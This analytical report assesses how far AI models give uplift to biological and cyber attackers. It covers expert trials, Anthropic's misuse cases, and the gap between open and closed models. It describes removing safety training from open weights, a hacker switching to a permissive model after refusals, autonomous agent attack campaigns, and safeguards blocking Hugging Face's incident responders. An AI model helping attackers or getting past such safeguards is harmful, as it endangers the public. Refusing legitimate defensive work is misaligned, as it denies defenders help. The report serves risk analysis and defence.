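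In a second exercise, five teams of three planned an imaginary attack. Each team had a biologist with a doctorate, an operations expert and a skilled AI user. The teams reported that the model gave moderate to high help at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. In a trial on chemical weapons, seven chemists with doctorates had access to the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic concluded from its chemical tests that the model helped people more when they had more scientific expertise and more skill at using it.

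The trials thus suggest that trained people gain more from AI than novices on open-ended problems, but that the two groups' gains differ little on work that mostly means finding and combining published information. In the written tests by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI often beat experts, but the experts had no AI, so the tests can't show which group gains more.

### Trained people in the laboratory

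All of these exercises scored written work. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned trained biologists to do laboratory work with or without a modern chatbot. Gupta and colleagues list a 2025 laboratory trial by Anthropic with eight people, which found no evidence of uplift, but they don't give the participants' training. Chan and colleagues mention junior researchers who successfully edited genes with help from the AI system CRISPR-GPT. Their success is evidence that the advice was usable, but it doesn't show how they would have done without it.

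It is hard to guess whether such a trial would show trained people gaining more from AI than novices. Trained people already have the hands-on skills that novices lack, so improved written advice should more easily help them finish experiments. They are also more likely to notice bad advice. But they may already know most of what the model would tell them, in which case it would save them only a few days.

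Recruiting comparable groups is also harder with experts. Novices are fairly interchangeable, but a biologist three years out of a doctorate differs greatly from one with twenty years in virology, and in small groups a few very skilled people could decide the result. One solution is a crossover trial, in which each expert does one task with AI and a similar one without it, in random order, so that experts are compared with themselves. The two tasks must be equally difficult, and the experts must not learn anything from the first that helps with the second.

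### Working scientists in Anthropic's records

Records of real use cover trained people whom no trial could recruit. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic described five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic believes no private company had published such evidence before. It withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries.

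| Who | Setting | What Claude did | Why intent is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of a research platform, many of them virologists | Civilian and military institutions | Blocked a grant application, but later helped to edit research papers | Apparently civilian work was to take place at a military institute |
| One researcher | A credible research institution | Helped with planning, data analysis and editing over several weeks | The work could help to spot a dangerous natural strain or to create one |
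| One customer of a reseller | A state-associated disease laboratory | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | The stated aim was to understand how a virus could be weakened |
| One researcher | A state-supported programme | Helped to catalogue and design toxins | The stated aim was new medicines |
| One researcher | A national research programme | Helped to redesign toxins and write progress reports | The researcher asked for deliberately vague descriptions |

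All five cases involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm. Four of the five had links to a state or military institution. The help varied widely. In the second case it was mostly clerical, because safeguards had confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models. In the third, it saved a lot of time for someone who apparently already had a laboratory and a research plan.

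Intent is hardest to judge in the people with the most training. Anthropic observes that an openly malicious request usually comes from someone unsophisticated, while a skilled person can limit their requests to things with an ordinary scientific use. Scientists may not even know the purpose of their own work, as with the thousands of people in the Soviet programme who believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

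To see how common such work was, Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in states it considers adversarial. It found about 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for harm. Anthropic concludes that state-linked scientists want to use its models for sensitive research, but that the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat.

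Lone novices may still be dangerous even though none appears in the five cases. Anthropic picked notable cases, and its 30-day review looked only at state institutions. Lone attackers should also be extremely rare. If Righetti's rates of intent applied to everyone in the three groups, whether or not they had the ability, only two or three people a year would try. Eight months of one company's records could easily include none of them.

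### Measuring uplift to groups and states

Righetti sorted possible biological attackers into five classes and analysed only the first two.

| Class | People and facilities | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Non-expert individuals | One to five people, with at most an undergraduate degree and a basic home set-up | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Highly skilled individuals | One to five people with relevant doctorates, perhaps with access to a university laboratory | $10,000 to $1 million |
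| Somewhat capable group | Up to tens of people with relevant doctorates, and a moderately sophisticated facility | $1 million to $100 million |
| Moderately capable group | More doctorates and purpose-built facilities, plausibly with state ties | $10 million to $1 billion |
| Highly capable group | A world-class team with the best facilities, probably with state ties | $100 million to $10 billion |

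The study covered only lone actors so that it could go into more depth, since states and well-funded groups might use different biological agents and follow different routes to harm. It also focused on lone actors because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves the most room for AI to change the outcome. AI could add risk by spreading known skills to more people or by increasing what the most skilled can do, and a study of lone actors mostly captures the first effect. Righetti therefore suggests treating the estimates as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI.

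By this table, even Anthropic's team exercises fall in a class for individuals. A team of three with one biologist fits the second class, while the team described in Anthropic's higher threshold has millions of dollars and would belong at least to the third. Anthropic still judges that Mythos 5 can probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially improve their chances of making a novel weapon. That is a reasonable inference from specialists' reports, but nobody has observed such a team using the model.

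A state programme won't volunteer for a trial, and AI may speed up its work without giving it a new ability that a test could detect. Anthropic reports that its own protein designers sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5. In an example with invented figures, a programme spends 20% of each six-month development cycle on design and 80% in the laboratory. Designing ten times as fast shortens the cycle to just under five months, so the programme completes 12 cycles in five years instead of 10. If each cycle has a 5% chance of success, its overall chance of success rises from 40% to 46%.

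This programme's chance of success has risen from 40% to 46%. Six percentage points is a large gain, though it raises the chance by only about a seventh, and the programme's scientists can't do anything they couldn't do before. A conventional trial would need more than 1,000 programmes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. How serious the gain is also depends on whether the state wants to use such a weapon, which no test of a model can measure.

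States may also be able to get more out of a model than the public can. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated state would have a significant chance of getting access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards if it made a determined attempt, for example by stealing the model. Anthropic doesn't currently believe that states are prioritizing such attempts.

Chan and colleagues want developers to report uplift separately for each kind of user, but for states the nearest substitute may be AI companies' usage records. Anthropic argues that AI providers will see activity that even governments can't. But these records show what people ask and very little of what happens afterwards in a laboratory. They also leave out work done on other models. In a separate case from the September report, a China-based defence researcher who used Claude to build electronic warfare software also ran another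 model on an internal network.

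## Do open models loosen the limits that bind lone actors?

When a model runs on an internal network, as the defence researcher's second one did, its developer can't see how it is used. Open-weight models offer the same privacy to anyone who can run them. Once a company publishes a model's parameters, it can't ban users, see what they ask or recall the copies. Anthropic could study 832 malicious hacking accounts only because their requests passed through its own service.

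Publishing the parameters also weakens a model's safeguards. A closed model usually has two kinds: training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, and separate filters that check its inputs and outputs. The developer can't force anyone who downloads the model to run the filters. The effects of the training are in the parameters, but users can often reverse them easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute.

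Refusal rates are therefore a weak guide to how much an open model could help an attacker. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a leading Chinese open model in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI treated the refusal results as a lower bound on misuse, because they cover only what a person can get by typing requests.

### What a lone actor gets from an open model

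The table shows what an open model without working safeguards gives a lone actor in each field.

| Resource | Lone hacker | Lone biological attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Written knowledge | Most of it | Most of it, including answers that closed models refuse |
| Skilled labour | A great deal, through software agents | Help with computer work only |
| Hands-on skill | Little, but hacking seldom requires any | Advice without practice |
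| Materials and facilities | None, but a computer is usually enough | None |
| Trusted colleagues | Agents that divide up the work | Answers to questions, but nobody to watch the experiment |
| Money | Cheaper labour | Savings on planning, none on the laboratory |
| Time | Much faster routine work | Faster planning, but living material grows no faster |

Closed models have at least as much biology knowledge as open ones, but their developers increasingly stop them from sharing it, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American developer Reflection AI, gives results for 13 open models on 398 high-risk biology requests. Reflection's own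 model, Beam, refused 65% of the requests, two others refused 77% and 61%, and the remaining ten each refused 36% or less.

The best evidence on hands-on skill is still Active Site's laboratory trial, in which AI gave novices no clear advantage. The models had no safety filters, so participants got roughly the help an unrestricted open model would provide. The open models of late 2026 are stronger than those models and probably give better advice, so a novice using one might do somewhat better.

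A colleague can help someone who is planning a crime, but can also go to the police. A private model can't report anyone, but it also can't watch an experiment, as the visiting scientists at Stepnogorsk could.

Open models do not loosen the limits on materials. Legal controls apply to pathogens, equipment and DNA orders, and suppliers have the same reasons to check a customer whichever model the customer used.

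### The cost of running the largest models

The strongest open models are too big for a home computer. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Park, 2026, *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real*). At one byte per parameter, the format in which CAISI ran GLM-5.2, the parameters fill 2.8 terabytes of memory. Holding them would take about 90 graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each, which would cost $180,000 at an assumed $2,000 a card. That is far above the $10,000 ceiling of RAND's OC2. Beam, with 501 billion parameters, would need about 16 such cards, and their $32,000 cost would still exceed the ceiling.

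Smaller models run on ordinary hardware but are weaker. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the performance of the best AI models within a year.

Renting an open model removes most of the money limit. Many companies run open models on their own machines and charge by use. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, against $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A budget of $1,000, RAND's ceiling for amateurs, would cover 21 runs with GLM-5.2, 840 with V4-Pro or 11 with Opus. However, V4-Pro got less far through the attack than the other models.

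But a hosting company, like the developer of a closed model, can keep records, set rules, close accounts and answer questions from the police. Not all hosting companies do, and the model's developer can't make them. A user who rents servers and runs the model on them gets more privacy but needs money and engineering skill. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 this way and had to reproduce some of Z.ai's published results to check that it had set the model up correctly. The graduate researcher in Zhang's example, who has used little beyond ordinary chatbots, would probably struggle to do the same.

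A lone actor with little money can't easily have a model that is strong, cheap and private at once. A small model run at home is up to a year behind, the operator of a hosted model may be watching, and running a private copy of one of the largest models costs about as much as a small company's computer room. Prices are falling and small models are improving, so this limit is probably temporary.

### Hacking

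Open models loosen the main limit on lone hackers, which is skilled labour, but some months later than closed models do. Three groups measured this delay in 2026.

| Source and date | Open model | Closed models at the same level |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | 4 months older on short tasks, almost 7 months older on long simulated attacks |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2, released in June | Opus 4.6, released in February |
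| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months older |

In 2025 AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. The tests differ too much to show whether the gap has narrowed or widened since July. Epoch AI estimates that open models are about four months behind on average across all abilities, so they appear to be further behind in hacking.

AISI regards the gap between open and closed models as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download an equally strong model. It cautioned that the gap might change, because in April 2026 two closed models made one of the largest jumps it had ever observed. Open models had not caught up by the summer. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the open model Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target in attempts to exploit 41 software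 flaws, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20.

The two agencies also ran Kimi K3 through a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best closed models, and finished all 32 in one of its ten attempts. The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended organisations by itself once someone had given it a way into the network. The simulation had no security staff and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would do against well-defended targets.

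Developers' own scores can make the gap look smaller. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known flaws, and came just behind them on a test of exploiting flaws. Z.ai's figures compare it only with models Z.ai chose. Epoch AI's estimate of 6 to 7 months is the better guide because it combines several tests and comes from a group with no model to sell. Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, but by mid-October Epoch AI was counting it as an open-weight model, so the partners' head start lasted about two months at most.

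Epoch AI also found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. That is within the budget RAND assigns to an amateur. Defenders who rely on the months open models take to catch up with closed ones may have much less time when a flaw is already public.

The argument against worrying about open models is that lone hackers have hardly needed them, since a hacker with access to the strongest model has little reason to use a weaker one. The hacktivist with 42 targets used Claude, a closed model, through stolen access keys. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers using AI to speed up target research, deception and malware development. According to the security vendor Transmit Security, Google found that these attackers often struggle to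 build capable models of their own and depend on established hosted ones.

Most of the published cases come from companies that run closed models and can't see private use of open ones. The NCSC, which sees attacks from the victims' side, cites both cheap open models and resold access to closed ones in explaining the rise since September.

In 2026, a Chinese-speaking hacker in Zhuhai, working alone, attempted to break into more than 460 targets, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The hacker used an agent running on an open DeepSeek model, accessed through DeepSeek's hosted service rather than a downloaded copy. Once started, the agent chose its targets without further instructions and changed course when an approach failed, but it didn't fully compromise anything. Working by hand, the same person took data from three organisations and ran commands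 on 11 other systems.

The hacker had also tried American models. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules and that it had disabled an account it believes the hacker used. Unit 42 infers that the hacker probably chose DeepSeek because it was the most permissive. If so, the loose rules of one hosted service mattered more in this case than being able to download the model. Unit 42 found the campaign because the agent exposed the operator's files to the internet, a mistake no careful hacker would make.

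The small number of victims is only partly reassuring, because the targets that escaped were protected by ordinary settings such as a required login. UT Austin RSOC, a security centre that serves public institutions in Texas, points out in *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) that such an attacker never has to consider whether a community college is worth an afternoon's work.

A second case from 2026 probably involved a group. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first 'near-autonomous' AI attack on government target in Taiwan* covers an account by the Israeli security firm Dream of how suspected Chinese hackers took more than 2,500 personnel records from Taiwan's government. CyberScoop reports that they used open-source models, while Axios refers to open-source agents, so it isn't clear whether the models were open. Dream stressed that a system this effective takes far more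 work than running a model. Lone actors still mostly lack that kind of skilled labour.

Open models may matter more from now on because closed ones are becoming harder to misuse. Anthropic's hacking cases suggest this, since none of them involved its most capable models. If the safeguards on the best closed models hold, the strongest unrestricted tool a lone hacker can get will be the best open model, and how far it trails the best closed models will limit what that person can do.

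Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the progress of open models has already settled the debate over restricting Anthropic's Mythos. That goes too far if open models still trail closed ones by six months, because software companies can fix many flaws in that time. The delay helps only if companies use it to make the fixes and their customers install them.

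Defenders also use open models, sometimes because the safeguards on closed ones interfere with their work. In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The company's security team first asked a leading American model to help analyse the attack, but its safeguards interfered. Hugging Face complained that such models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", according to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026). The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. SC Media quotes the company's advice to have a capable model vetted and ready to run in-house before an incident, which also keeps stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the organisation.

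In Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, responds to the breach by calling for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". AISI agrees that open models have benefits. Users can keep their data private, adapt a model to their own work and rely on it not to change. Some safety research also requires access to the parameters.

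Zhang doubts that these benefits outweigh the help to attackers, because a defender has to guard every route and an attacker needs only one to succeed. AI tools are also still too unreliable for defenders to trust them in the systems that attackers most want to reach. Experts in an early poll leaned towards the view that offence has the advantage, at least in the short term. Restricted-access programmes could give defenders some of what they need without open release, but a company in the middle of a break-in can't wait to be vetted.

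### Biology

In biology, open models loosen the limit on written knowledge and leave the other limits roughly unchanged. Their knowledge is already close to that of the best closed models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biological and hacking tasks, and that it refused none of them. "A few months" is vaguer than the hacking estimates.

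A more exact figure would matter less here than in hacking, because open models already outscore human experts on the written tests. Reflection reports the following results for the 13 open models it compared.

| Test | Human experts | Beam | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical virology problems | 21% | 52% | 56% (GLM-5.2) |
| Laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens | 31% | 61% | 61% (Beam) |
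| Advanced research problems | 14% | 38% | 48% (Kimi K3) |

Even the weakest of the 13 models scored 48% on the pathogen test. The comparisons with people are rough because the experts mostly answered questions from their own specialities, while the models answered everything. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly finds that AI models in general now do better than people with doctorates at writing protocols and diagnosing laboratory problems. If defenders once had time to prepare before an open model could answer such questions, that time has passed.

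The trials with novices showed that a model's high scores don't carry over directly to a beginner who uses it. Unrestricted answers would probably help the graduate researcher more, because someone with bench skills and laboratory access is closer to being limited only by knowledge.

### Comparing each release with the last

Developers of open models usually justify a release by its marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond what people can already get. OpenAI did so in August 2025 for its open-weight language model gpt-oss. It tested gpt-oss under worst-case assumptions about misuse and found that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about practical biological skill. Zhang notes that the leading open models of the time did about as well. OpenAI concluded that the release could add somewhat to the biological abilities of open models, and released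 the model.

Reflection applied the same reasoning to Beam in November 2026. Its policy rates a model's risk as "Limited" if the model does not materially widen the threat compared with similar open models, and Beam got that rating for biological weapons, chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control. Part of the evidence for biology was a trial in which 20 people with no degree-level training in science had five hours to write a plan for making a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. An expert scored the plans, and the trial involved no laboratory work.

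People using Kimi K3 averaged 6.6 points, and people using Beam averaged 0.4. But 17 of the 20 plans scored zero, and one person using Kimi K3 earned 56 of that group's 66 points. Reflection acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant and concludes that neither model gives novices material help.

The trial is too small to support that conclusion on its own. If a model raised the share of novices whose plans scored above zero from 10% to 50%, a trial with ten people per group would detect the change only about 30% of the time. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can compare the two models but can't measure uplift from either. The low scores are still some evidence that five hours with a 2026 open model isn't enough for most people with no scientific training to write a good plan.

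The one high score deserves more attention than the averages, because the danger from a very large group lies in its exceptions. Righetti estimates that about one in a thousand people without a science degree could make a known virus. A model could help a few unusual people a great deal while the typical score stayed at zero.

Refusals also complicate the comparison. Beam refuses dangerous biology requests far more often than Kimi K3 does. If the participants used both models with their safety training intact, some of Beam's lower score may come from refusals, which users of a downloaded copy can remove. In that case the trial would measure Beam as Reflection published it, but would be weaker evidence of what the model can do.

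The main objection to judging models by marginal risk is that the baseline keeps rising, because each developer compares its model with those already released. Suppose each release raises a lone actor's chance of success by a tenth, which no trial of affordable size could detect. After eight releases the chance has more than doubled, although every developer truthfully reported an immaterial change. In a small real example, Beam had the highest score of the 13 models on the pathogen test, 0.3 percentage points above GLM-5.2, and that score is now part of the baseline for the next developer.

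Reflection's method does answer the question that a single developer faces. Anyone who wants an open model can already download Kimi K3, so keeping Beam private would take nothing away from them. But no developer has to account for the combined risk from all the releases. Publishing a second comparison, with people who have only the internet, would show how much the whole series of releases has changed the risk. The Frontier Model Forum's idea of a fixed baseline year would do the same. The laboratory trials that Reflection says it has begun for more capable models would be a natural place to include an internet-only group.

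### What terrorists have done with open models

There seems to be no published case of a terrorist relying on an open-weight model for an attack. The nearest evidence is a test in which Tech Against Terrorism, an online watchdog supported by the United Nations' counter-terrorism directorate, sent more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist cases to 27 AI models. DW reports that 32% of the requests produced usable information. Open models without their safety controls complied with almost every request, according to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026).

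Those results measure what models will answer, and an attack requires much more than an answer. According to the World Border Security Congress, Europol finds that most terrorist attacks still rely on simple weapons such as knives, vehicles and home-made explosives. A lack of information was rarely the obstacle to such attacks. In a paper for the Hudson Institute, Broekaert and Clarke argue for a sober view of how Islamic State adopts new technology, but they still name open models as one of two matters that counterterrorism agencies should not overlook.

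Open models may reduce the chance of catching a lone biological attacker more than they increase the attacker's abilities. Anthropic found its five biology cases only because the scientists had used its service. If someone asks a private copy of an open model the same questions, no provider can see them. But that person still has to obtain materials, so the suppliers who check customers and screen DNA orders may be the only outsiders able to notice.
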